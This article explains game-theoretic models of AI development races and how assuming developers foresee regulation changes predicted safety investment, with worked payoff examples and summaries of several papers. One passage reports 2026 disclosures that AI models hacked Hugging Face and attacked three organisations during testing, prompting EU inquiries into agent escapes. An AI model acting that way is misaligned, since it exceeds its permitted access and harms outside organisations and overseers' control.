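# Do rivals in an AI race expect regulation? How the assumption changes predicted safety investment

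## What does it mean for a rival to anticipate regulation?

An AI race is a contest in which several developers work towards similar systems and each gains by finishing ahead of the others. Economists and AI researchers study these races with formal models, which specify what each developer can choose and what it earns from every combination of choices, and then work out what a self-interested developer would do. They usually focus on safety investment, which is the money, compute, staff or time a developer devotes to making its system safe, at the expense of some speed. Any such model needs an assumption about what developers expect from governments. A naive rival responds to present conditions and ignores any later action by a regulator. An anticipating rival expects a regulator to intervene later and takes that into account now.

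### Speed, safety and harm to others

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain why speed and safety conflict. Testing a system and studying its likely social effects take time and money that a company could use to build a less constrained system sooner. A company gives up the most by doing this work when being first is very profitable, for instance because early customers find it costly to switch or because the leader can hire scarce talent before others do.

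Customers, courts and regulators normally push companies towards safety. Askell and colleagues think this pressure is weaker for AI, partly because buyers can seldom judge how safe a complex system is. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and a company that does not pay for it has too little reason to prevent it. This can create a collective action problem, in which every developer might prefer the whole industry to move at a safer pace but none wants to slow down alone.

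Expecting regulation can give a company reason to move more slowly and take more care. One reason to wait is that a company entering a market later can be more certain about the rules. A company that plans far enough ahead also has a reason to be careful now, because unsafe products may bring burdensome regulation on the whole industry.

Developers today face several interventions with known dates. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register with the state by that day, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. From then on they must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The registration portal is already open, and National Law Review's *New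 York RAISE Act* adds that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026 that takes effect on the same day, but its annual independent audits become mandatory only on 1 January 2028, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. In the European Union, the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Commission had sent requests for information under these powers but had announced no formal proceedings against a frontier developer.

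### Three things a developer may foresee

A developer can "anticipate regulation" in different senses. In the simplest, it expects that a regulator will act at all. Even a statute that sets a date leaves some doubt about this. In the United States the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text is not yet public. A developer preparing for the Illinois audits should therefore allow for some chance, perhaps a small one, that they never take effect.

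A developer may also foresee how the rule will depend on present conduct. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The European Commission then asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January, while a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The regulator's next step in this case depends on what the developers have done. But good conduct may not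 bring lenient treatment, because a regulator may raise the standard if it takes that conduct as proof that developers can do more (economists call this the ratchet effect).

Anticipating regulation also means predicting how other developers will react, both to the rule and to each other. On the day the Illinois House passed the audit bill, OpenAI released a voluntary Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. A competitor could reasonably infer that OpenAI expected those rules to bind, but the framework is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's safety investment, since a company can publish one without spending more on safety.

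Race models can define types of anticipation by these expectations. A developer shows fixed-rule anticipation if it expects a later rule but treats the rule's content as independent of its own conduct. A developer could easily view New York's registration deadline this way, because nothing it does alone in December is likely to move the date. A developer shows responsive-rule anticipation if it expects a later rule and recognizes that the rule's content or adoption depends on what developers do now. A naive rival does not expect a later rule, although it may judge its competitors shrewdly.

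### A race between two developers

A small game makes the differences concrete. Its numbers are invented for illustration and come from no published model.

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to build fast or carefully. The market is worth 10. If both work at the same pace, they split it equally. If only one goes fast, it gets 8 and the careful one gets 2. Careful work costs the developer 1. Fast work costs the developer 2 in expected recalls and lost customers. It also does expected harm of 10 to outsiders, for which the developer pays nothing. Two careful developers therefore earn 4 each, and two fast ones earn 3 each. If only one goes fast, it earns 6 and the careful one earns 1.

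A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B is careful, A earns 6 by going fast and 4 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 3 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Going fast is A's best response in both cases, and the same is true for B. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both developers to go fast. Outsiders then bear expected harm of 20, and both developers are worse off than if both were careful.

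That is the race with no regulator, as in the well-known race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Now add a regulator that can order every fast developer to repair its system. A repair costs the developer 3 and prevents the harm of 10 to outsiders. Enforcing the order costs the regulator 12 in staff, litigation and delay to useful products, however many developers it covers. The regulator weighs this cost against the harm the order would prevent.

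Suppose first that the regulator announces its rule before the developers choose, and that it has commitment, meaning it can bind itself in advance to a rule it might later prefer to change. It promises to order repairs even if only one developer goes fast. A fast developer now earns 3 against a careful competitor and 0 against a fast one, while a careful developer still earns 4 and 1. Both developers therefore build carefully, and the regulator never has to spend the 12.

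A late-moving regulator, by contrast, chooses its rule after seeing what developers have done. The way to solve this version is backward induction, which means working from the last move to the first so that each player foresees the later moves. If both developers have gone fast, the regulator can prevent harm of 20 at a cost of 12, and it acts. If only one has, the regulator would spend 12 to prevent 10, and it stays out. A developer that sees this coming knows that it can safely be the only one to race. Its best response to a careful competitor is speed, and its best response to a fast competitor is care. In equilibrium one developer races and the other does not. (There is a further equilibrium in which each chooses at random and goes fast two times in three.)

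| What the developers choose | No regulator | Rule announced first | Regulator moves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |
| One fast, one careful | 6 for the fast one, 1 for the careful one | 3 for the fast one, 1 for the careful one | 6 for the fast one, 1 for the careful one |
| Both fast | 3 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Equilibrium without random choice | Both fast | Both careful | One fast, one careful |

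Suppose the late-moving regulator threatens to act against a single fast developer. If both developers believed the threat, both would be careful and the regulator would never have to carry it out. This is a Nash equilibrium, because no player would gain by changing plans. But it is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires every player's plan to be a best response from every point of the game onward, including points that the players never reach. If one developer were fast, the regulator would rather not act, so the threat is empty. The outcome in which both are careful could be restored only if the regulator committed to carrying out the threat.

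Rivals facing the same late-moving regulator behave differently depending on their foresight. Two naive rivals look only at present payoffs, so both build fast, and the repair order then leaves them with nothing. Two developers with fixed-rule anticipation expect the order to fall on any fast system, so both are careful and never discover that a lone racer would have escaped the order. With responsive-rule anticipation, one developer races and the other is careful. These results depend on the numbers chosen. If acting cost the regulator less, it would order repairs from a single fast developer too, and responsive-rule anticipation would then also make both careful.

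### How many steps ahead?

Equilibrium analysis makes the strong assumption that each developer predicts the others' choices correctly. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, set out a less demanding alternative from behavioural game theory called level-k reasoning. A level-0 player forms no beliefs about others, and the modeller stipulates what it does. A level-1 player best responds to level-0 play, a level-2 player to level-1 play, and so on. Each player above level 0 therefore assumes that the others think one step less than it does. In symbols, a⁽ᵏ⁾ = BR(a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾), where a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the action of a level-k player and BR stands for best response. Experiments on human subjects have found depths of about four at most.

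Suppose the level-0 developer builds fast in the game with the late-moving regulator. A level-1 developer expects a fast competitor and builds carefully, because it knows that two fast developers would trigger the repair order. A level-2 developer expects a careful competitor and builds fast. A level-3 developer builds carefully again, and the pattern continues. An outsider who sees a developer racing therefore cannot tell whether it has ignored the regulator or expects its competitor to be careful. Zhang and Sarkar found the same problem in a bargaining game that earlier researchers had used to measure depth of reasoning, where level-2 players make exactly the same proposal as level-0 players. They therefore use only games in which each depth being tested leads to a different action. Nobody can redesign a real AI race to do this, so firms' conduct alone is rather weak evidence of how far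 ahead they look.

Level-k players can also misjudge each other. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated a self-driving car among human drivers in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*. They warn that a level-k decision may turn out badly when the other party is not at the assumed level. They prefer the cognitive hierarchy approach, in which a player assigns probabilities to all the lower levels. In the two-developer game, a developer should build carefully if it thinks its competitor is more than two-thirds likely to race.

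How deeply a developer reasons about its competitors is separate from whether it anticipates what the regulator will do. A developer might think four steps into its competitors' plans and still give no weight to a law that takes effect next year.

### Fixed plans and plans that react

Models also differ in whether developers can change course. Under an open-loop plan, a developer commits at the start to a full schedule of safety investment. Under a feedback plan, it decides at the start how it will respond to events, for example by spending more on safety while it has a comfortable lead and less when a competitor catches up. Li and colleagues' simulated car adjusts similarly. At every time step, its software updates its estimate of how the other driver reasons and replans the next few moves.

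A rival can react to regulation without anticipating it. A naive rival with a feedback plan may raise its safety investment on the day a rule takes effect, but until then it behaves as though no rule were coming. An anticipating rival with an open-loop plan may have budgeted for the Illinois audits from the beginning, and would keep paying for them even if Congress overrode the law. The difference between feedback and open-loop plans matters most under responsive-rule anticipation. A developer's early conduct can influence only the regulator if competitors follow fixed schedules, but if they react to what they see, it also influences how fast they build, and through them the rule that all of them will eventually face.

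## What do AI race models predict when developers do not look ahead?

In the best-known AI race models, developers do not anticipate new regulation, even when they reason strategically about their rivals. Either the model has no regulator, or the regulator's policy is already in force when the race begins. The models differ a good deal in how much else developers can work out. In some, developers work out nothing and copy whoever is doing well.

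### One race, one move

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

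A team earns 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's system works, the team earns 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0 and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e = 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, teams differ a lot in capability and gain little by cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. (In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real situation, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.) All teams then choose the same s, and each wins one time in n. If one team reduces its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e if the system works, which happens with probability s, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, and its system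 is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, and so

s = µ / (en),

up to a maximum of 1. Teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them, and when they mind losing more.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. At that level, overtaking the leader is no longer worth the extra risk to the runner-up. Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following probabilities of disaster.

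| Teams | Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. It can make disaster less likely when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner of a large field is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to skimp on safety. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

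The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know the odds of disaster, and each correctly predicts how the others choose their precautions. (The paper adds that teams might reach the same equilibrium with less thought, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.) But all teams move once, at the same time, and no regulator acts before or after. Policy enters only as advice: encourage teams to merge (lowering n), build trust between them (lowering e), and steer research towards methods that reward skill over risk-taking (raising µ). The model can represent a race between five teams or between two, but not one in which five teams expect a merger next year.

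### Learning by imitation

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers do not even anticipate what their rivals will do. The race takes W rounds at speed 1. A safe developer moves at that speed and pays a cost c each round. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a speed s greater than 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds. (Armstrong and colleagues used c and s for capability and precautions.) Each round yields a benefit b, which two competing developers share in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first also wins a much larger prize, B, and developers that finish together split it. An unsafe developer has a probability p_r of losing everything to a setback or disaster. Its conduct may also be discovered in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

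If the prize is close, B/W is far larger than b and c, so b and c hardly affect the payoffs. In units of B/W, the average payoffs per round are roughly as follows.

| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer earns | (1 − p_r)s | (1 − p_r)s/2 |

Han and colleagues use s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6 as an example. With these values, two safe developers earn 0.5 each and two unsafe ones earn 0.3 each. If an unsafe developer faces a safe one, the unsafe developer earns 0.6 and the safe one earns nothing. Two developers that reasoned about these payoffs would both choose to be unsafe, although both would earn more if both were safe.

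Han and colleagues' developers do not reason about it. Each follows one of three strategies. It may always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy its opponent's previous move. Strategies spread through a population of 100 developers by imitation:

1. Each developer earns the average payoff of its strategy against the strategies that the others currently use.
2. One developer compares its payoff, f_A, with the payoff of another, f_B.
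3. It copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A))). The number β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. If β is 0, the developer might as well toss a coin. If β is 0.1, as in the paper's main examples, it copies a competitor that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%.
4. Very rarely, a developer tries a strategy at random. The newcomer's strategy either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next such experiment.

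The prediction is the share of time that the population spends under each strategy in the long run.

None of these steps involves foresight. A developer looks at what another strategy earns under present conditions and decides whether to copy it. It has no beliefs about what its competitors or a regulator will do next. The third strategy reacts to an opponent's last move without predicting the next one. Regulation appears only as the probability that unsafe conduct is discovered, which is the same in every round.

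The payoffs show when regulation would help. Developers as a group do better if all are safe when 1/2 is greater than (1 − p_r)s/2, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads is a different matter. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, the safe strategy earns more if 1/2 + 0 is greater than (1 − p_r)s + (1 − p_r)s/2, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

Game theorists call a strategy that passes this test risk-dominant. In a large population, it is more likely to replace the other strategy than to be replaced by it. For s = 1.5, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers become safe without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe conduct spreads even though everyone would be better off with safety, so regulation helps. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. Below 33%, unsafe conduct spreads and leaves everyone better off, so enforcing safety would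 stifle useful work. When more than two developers compete in each race, the dilemma zone grows and there is no longer a range in which developers become safe without regulation, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat the safe ones.

If the prize B is very distant, the benefit b from each round matters more, and developers can take too few risks instead of too many. With b = 4, c = 1 and no monitoring, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones earn an average of 2(1 − p_r) each. The group therefore does better without precautions at any risk below 50%, but safe or conditionally safe strategies can still take over at some of these risks. Han and colleagues conclude that policy in such a race may need to encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring less.

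The warning against over-regulation depends heavily on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. In the basic model, a disaster destroys only the earnings of the developer that caused it. An extension spreads the loss among competitors but still does not count losses to people outside the race. If fast work also harms the public, as in the invented two-developer race, society would want precautions at lower levels of risk than developers would.

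The predictions also depend on assuming a uniform population. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modelled the same race on networks, where developers compete with and copy only those they have ties to. On a regular grid, the results were almost unchanged. When a few developers had many ties and most had few, unsafe conduct became rarer at nearly every level of speed and risk, and less regulation was needed. They suggest that a regulator could concentrate on the few well-connected developers and rely on others to copy them.

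### Pledges with penalties

A regulator that does not know how risky a race is cannot tell whether the race is in the dilemma zone. Earlier work by Han's group found that punishing all unsafe conduct reduces risk-taking even where risk-taking benefits everyone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets developers choose whether they can be punished. Before a race, two developers can pledge to be safe, and the pledge holds only if both sign. The pledge is separate from the regulator's commitment. If a developer signs and then breaks the pledge, either its competitor or an outside institution slows it down. A competitor that does this also loses some speed. A developer that refuses to sign can race without penalty.

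There are now five strategies:

- sign, keep the pledge and punish a competitor that breaks it;
- sign and keep the pledge, but never punish;
- sign and cheat;
- refuse to sign and race;
- refuse to sign and be safe anyway.

Developers that use either of the first two strategies race if the other side refuses to sign, which explains most of the result. A developer that refuses gains no head start, because its opponent also races and both earn (1 − p_r)s/2. Two signatories that keep their word earn 1/2 each. Apart from the small cost of making the pledge, signing therefore does better exactly when p_r is above 1 − 1/s, which is also when developers as a group prefer safety. The choice that earns more spreads even if no developer estimates the risk. With s = 1.5 and a risk of 60%, signatories earn 0.5 when they meet each other, and refusers earn 0.3. With a risk of 10%, signatories still earn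 0.5 but refusers earn 0.675, so refusing spreads.

In the simulations, developers who refused the pledge and raced prevailed at low risk. Those who signed and punished cheats prevailed in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and those who developed safely without a pledge prevailed at high risk. Some cheats survived when punishing them slowed the punishers just as much. An outside institution produced similar results, including over-regulation when developers could not opt out.

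In this model, a penalty for breaking a pledge can deter developers even though they do not foresee it. Occasionally a developer breaks its pledge, loses speed and earns less, so the others do not copy it. A regulator's threat would have no effect on these developers if nobody ever tested it, whereas the threat alone was enough in the two-developer race with an announced rule.

### Regulators in plain view

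*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds regulators that make their own choices. It studies a proposal for regulatory markets, in which governments set safety targets and require AI companies to hire a licensed private regulator to check compliance. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing. In the main examples, a high-quality regulator spends 1 unit and detects an unsafe company with 60% probability, while a low-quality one spends nothing and detects none. The regulator slows any unsafe company it catches to half the speed of a safe one.

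Companies see the regulator's effort before they choose. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a high-quality regulator (the conditional strategy). A company with the conditional strategy still does not anticipate regulation, because it responds to what the regulator has already done, as a naive developer with a feedback plan would. Companies also adopt this strategy by copying others that did well with it, and regulators likewise copy successful regulators.

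Bova and colleagues ask how a government should pay regulators. A bounty pays a regulator g for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant incentive" pays g for every company a regulator oversees, but the government takes the money back if the regulator missed an unsafe one, so the government needs some monitoring of its own. With g = 1.2, their formulas give regulators the following average profits.

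| What companies do | Bounty, high-quality regulator | Bounty, low-quality regulator | Vigilant incentive, high-quality regulator | Vigilant incentive, low-quality regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails when companies use the conditional strategy. A good regulator deters them all, so it catches nobody and loses money. Other regulators learn to spend nothing, and companies in the dilemma zone become unsafe again. The vigilant incentive pays for deterrence even when there is nobody to catch, so a good regulator earns more against conditional companies. But if companies have drifted into always being safe, as in the first row, a low-quality regulator still gets paid even though it does nothing. Regulators then become lax, and some unsafe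 conduct returns. In the dilemma zone, many but not all regulators invest under this incentive.

Bova and colleagues also solved the model by backward induction. A regulator that foresees how companies will respond invests whenever g is greater than 1, the extra cost of good testing. In the part of the dilemma zone where good testing deters unsafe work, every regulator would invest when g = 1.2. Imitation and foresight lead to the same prediction under the bounty, but under the vigilant incentive foresight leads to full investment and imitation to only partial investment. This suggests that the assumption can change a prediction, although the foresight here belongs to a regulator that moves first, so companies never have to guess what it will do.

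Bova and colleagues' results on over-regulation support the doubt about Han and colleagues' measure of welfare. A government regulator that always tests well removes unsafe conduct from the dilemma zone, but it also punishes companies in cases where risk-taking would raise welfare. When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of society's benefit from having AI sooner, over-regulation is no longer an important concern.

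### Policy as a number

In two other models, the government does not act. The modeller sets a policy, finds the equilibrium, and repeats the calculation with a different policy.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the price of compute, which a government could influence through taxes or subsidies. Developers simultaneously decide how much compute to buy for performance and how much for safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. A disaster hurts everyone. Performance grows with the compute used for performance, raised to a power β. Safety grows with the compute used for safety, raised to a power α, but falls as performance rises, because more capable systems are harder to make safe. The parameter θ measures how steeply safety falls as performance rises.

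When compute prices rise, developers buy less for both purposes, which can raise or lower safety. If every developer scales all its compute by the same factor, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by that factor raised to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a higher price makes everyone halve their compute spending. With θ = 2, the odds improve by about 41%, because systems are less capable and easier to control. With θ = 0.5, they worsen by about 16%. Jensen and colleagues find that among identical developers, a higher price raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Policymakers would find this condition hard to apply because there is little evidence on how safety scales with compute.

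Subsidies also have mixed effects. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. But a small subsidy can do harm if capable systems are hard to make safe, because helping a lagging developer catch up intensifies the race. A narrow lead has a similar effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model when capabilities are public. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers know the prices and the technology and correctly predict each other's choices, but they choose only once, facing a single price that is already set.

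*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", in which AI systems go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research and keeps that share throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5%. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a valuable business and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5.

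Slower research gives safety research more time to accumulate. Gan calls the resulting cut in cumulative risk, per month of delay, the value of a month. In the main calibration this value is high when labs race and falls as they slow down. Labs go on slowing until it drops to their "hurdle", the smallest cut in risk for which they will accept another month. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all labs, the hurdle is just the discount rate, r, of 0.25% a month. A lab acting alone has a higher hurdle:

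Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3% a month.

The first term is the discount rate multiplied by N, the number of labs, because a lab that slows down alone reduces only its own share of the industry's risk, which is a third when there are three labs. The second term reflects the prize the lab may lose, where κ is how much arriving early matters and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The hurdle rises from 5.0% with two labs to 10.6% with four. Gan gives each new lab its own compute. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool among competitors, and they also find a shift towards speed.

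| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The speed of the race is an input to the model, so these figures are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend 50% of their compute on capability research. The model estimates how much a common rule would change that speed, and the size of the change depends on the assumed danger. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers that probability by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

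Restraint by one lab reduces the probability of catastrophe about a quarter as much as a common rule binding all three. If a single lab adopts the common rule's share, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board oversight committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not address speed. In the model, it leaves the hurdle at 8.3%, so the race does not slow. Audits might still lead companies to spend more on safety. But if every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would also raise their research share to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would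 fall only to about 54%. The same safety spending under a common rule would lower it to 4%.

The labs in Gan's model look further ahead than any of the other developers here, weighing arrival dates, the danger of catastrophe and their rivals' research over a period of years, but they don't expect policy to change. The accord states that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a real company might adjust to that prospect now. Gan argues that if the four layers did become law, labs would still be free to choose their speed. This compares the situations with and without such laws but leaves out how labs would behave during the transition. Gan acknowledges that the fixed research shares are a limitation of the model and that strategies that change over time could alter the speed of the race.

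### The case for simple models, and the price

Han and colleagues and Cimpeanu and colleagues both say they use models because data on AI races are scarce. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can seldom predict a technology's effects until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to control. A simple model at least shows which facts would matter. Han and colleagues' early race reduces to two inequalities in speed and risk, which anyone can check and dispute. Jensen and colleagues let developers choose two quantities instead of one, and even then had to find the equilibria by computer. Adding a regulator with its own aims, and developers with beliefs about it, would introduce several more quantities that nobody can measure.

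Imitation may also describe how some companies behave. Bova and colleagues argue that firms are unsure what a new application of AI is worth, try things out and copy those that succeed. In a footnote, they make the serious concession that large companies may be more forward-looking than small ones and less inclined to copy their peers, particularly in the competition to build large language models. Their examples use a population of 50 AI companies, which is closer to the many businesses that build products on AI than to the handful that train frontier models.

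In a model without foresight, a change of policy alters behaviour only once it takes effect. Suppose, in Han and colleagues' example with s = 1.5 and a risk of 60%, that legislators pass a law now that will halve whatever an unsafe developer expects to earn from next year. Until then, an unsafe developer still earns 0.6 against a safe one, compared with 0.5 for mutual safety, so unsafe conduct keeps spreading. Next year the 0.6 becomes 0.3, and the 0.3 that two unsafe developers earn becomes 0.15. Safety is then the risk-dominant strategy, since 0.5 + 0 is greater than 0.3 + 0.15.

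Even then, developers may respond slowly. If everyone is unsafe when the law arrives, the first developer to try safety earns nothing while its competitors earn 0.15, so safety can spread only after some developers adopt it by chance. Equilibrium models, such as those by Jensen and colleagues and by Gan, have no such lag because developers move straight to the new equilibrium when the policy changes. But in both kinds of model, developers neither prepare early for a rule nor hurry to finish before it takes effect. OpenAI fitted a governance framework to the Illinois audit bill before it became law, which a naive developer would have had no reason to do.

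## What do the models predict when developers do look ahead?

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 model developers who reason backward from later moves to earlier ones. Two describe companies in a supply chain that know, before they build anything, what safety standard the government will enforce. The other two describe competing firms with no regulator, where each firm decides how far to push a dangerous technology by predicting what the other will do. Looking ahead increases safety in some of these cases and reduces it in others.

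### A weak floor on the finished product

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study two companies that build a product one after the other. A generalist develops a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist then adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can make the product safer. The government may set a minimum safety level, or floor, for the generalist's model, the specialist's finished product, or both. After it announces the floors, the companies agree how to split the revenue. The generalist then invests, followed by the specialist. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

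In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that customers pay for. Let x be the safety level of the generalist's model and y the level of the finished product. The profits are

generalist: δry − c₀x²

specialist: (1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²

where r is what customers pay for each unit of safety, δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, and c₀ and c₁ measure how costly safety work is. Because costs rise with the square of the work, each further improvement costs more than the last. The examples below set r and both costs to 1, as Laufer and colleagues do in theirs, and give each company half the revenue.

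The specialist moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. At the margin, safety earns it 1/2 per unit and costs it 2(y − x) per unit. These are equal when it has added 1/4, whatever level the generalist handed over. The generalist knows this, so each unit of safety it adds raises the final level by one unit, and it also adds 1/4. Without regulation, the product therefore reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

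Suppose the government sets a safety floor of 0.4 for the finished product, which already reaches 0.5, and none for the generalist's model. If the generalist invests nothing, the specialist has to raise safety from 0 to 0.4 alone. That costs the specialist 0.16 and brings in 0.2, so it complies and makes a small profit. The generalist also earns 0.2, more than the 0.1875 it earned before. A generalist that looks ahead therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

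Without the floor, the generalist would have lost by stopping, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 and the generalist would have earned just 0.125. The floor guarantees that someone else will make up most of what the generalist leaves out. In this example, the generalist gains by stopping whenever half the floor exceeds 0.1875, so every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A lower floor has no effect, and a floor of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety below the unregulated level.

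Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor of this kind exists whenever costs are quadratic and both companies get a share of the revenue. The reason is clearest for a floor just under the unregulated level, where the generalist can do the least that keeps the specialist in business and save a sizeable part of its costs while giving up almost no revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the generalist has the larger share of the revenue. With the costs used here, it runs from 0.45 to 0.5 if the generalist gets a fifth and from about 0.30 to 0.5 if it gets four-fifths.

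This harm occurs only if the generalist anticipates the specialist's obligation. Laufer and colleagues do not model a naive generalist, but their formulas imply that it would still add 0.25, the specialist would add another 0.25, and the floor of 0.4 would have no effect. Under a strict floor, however, a naive generalist does worse than one that looks ahead. Suppose the finished product must reach 1. After receiving a model at 0.25, the specialist would have to spend more than it could earn, so it would abandon the product. A generalist that foresees this adds 0.29, just enough for the specialist to continue, and the product reaches the market at the required level.

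### When floors help both companies

The next table gives the outcome under several combinations of floors, calculated from the same formulas.

| Floors | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
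| Generalist 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Generalist 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

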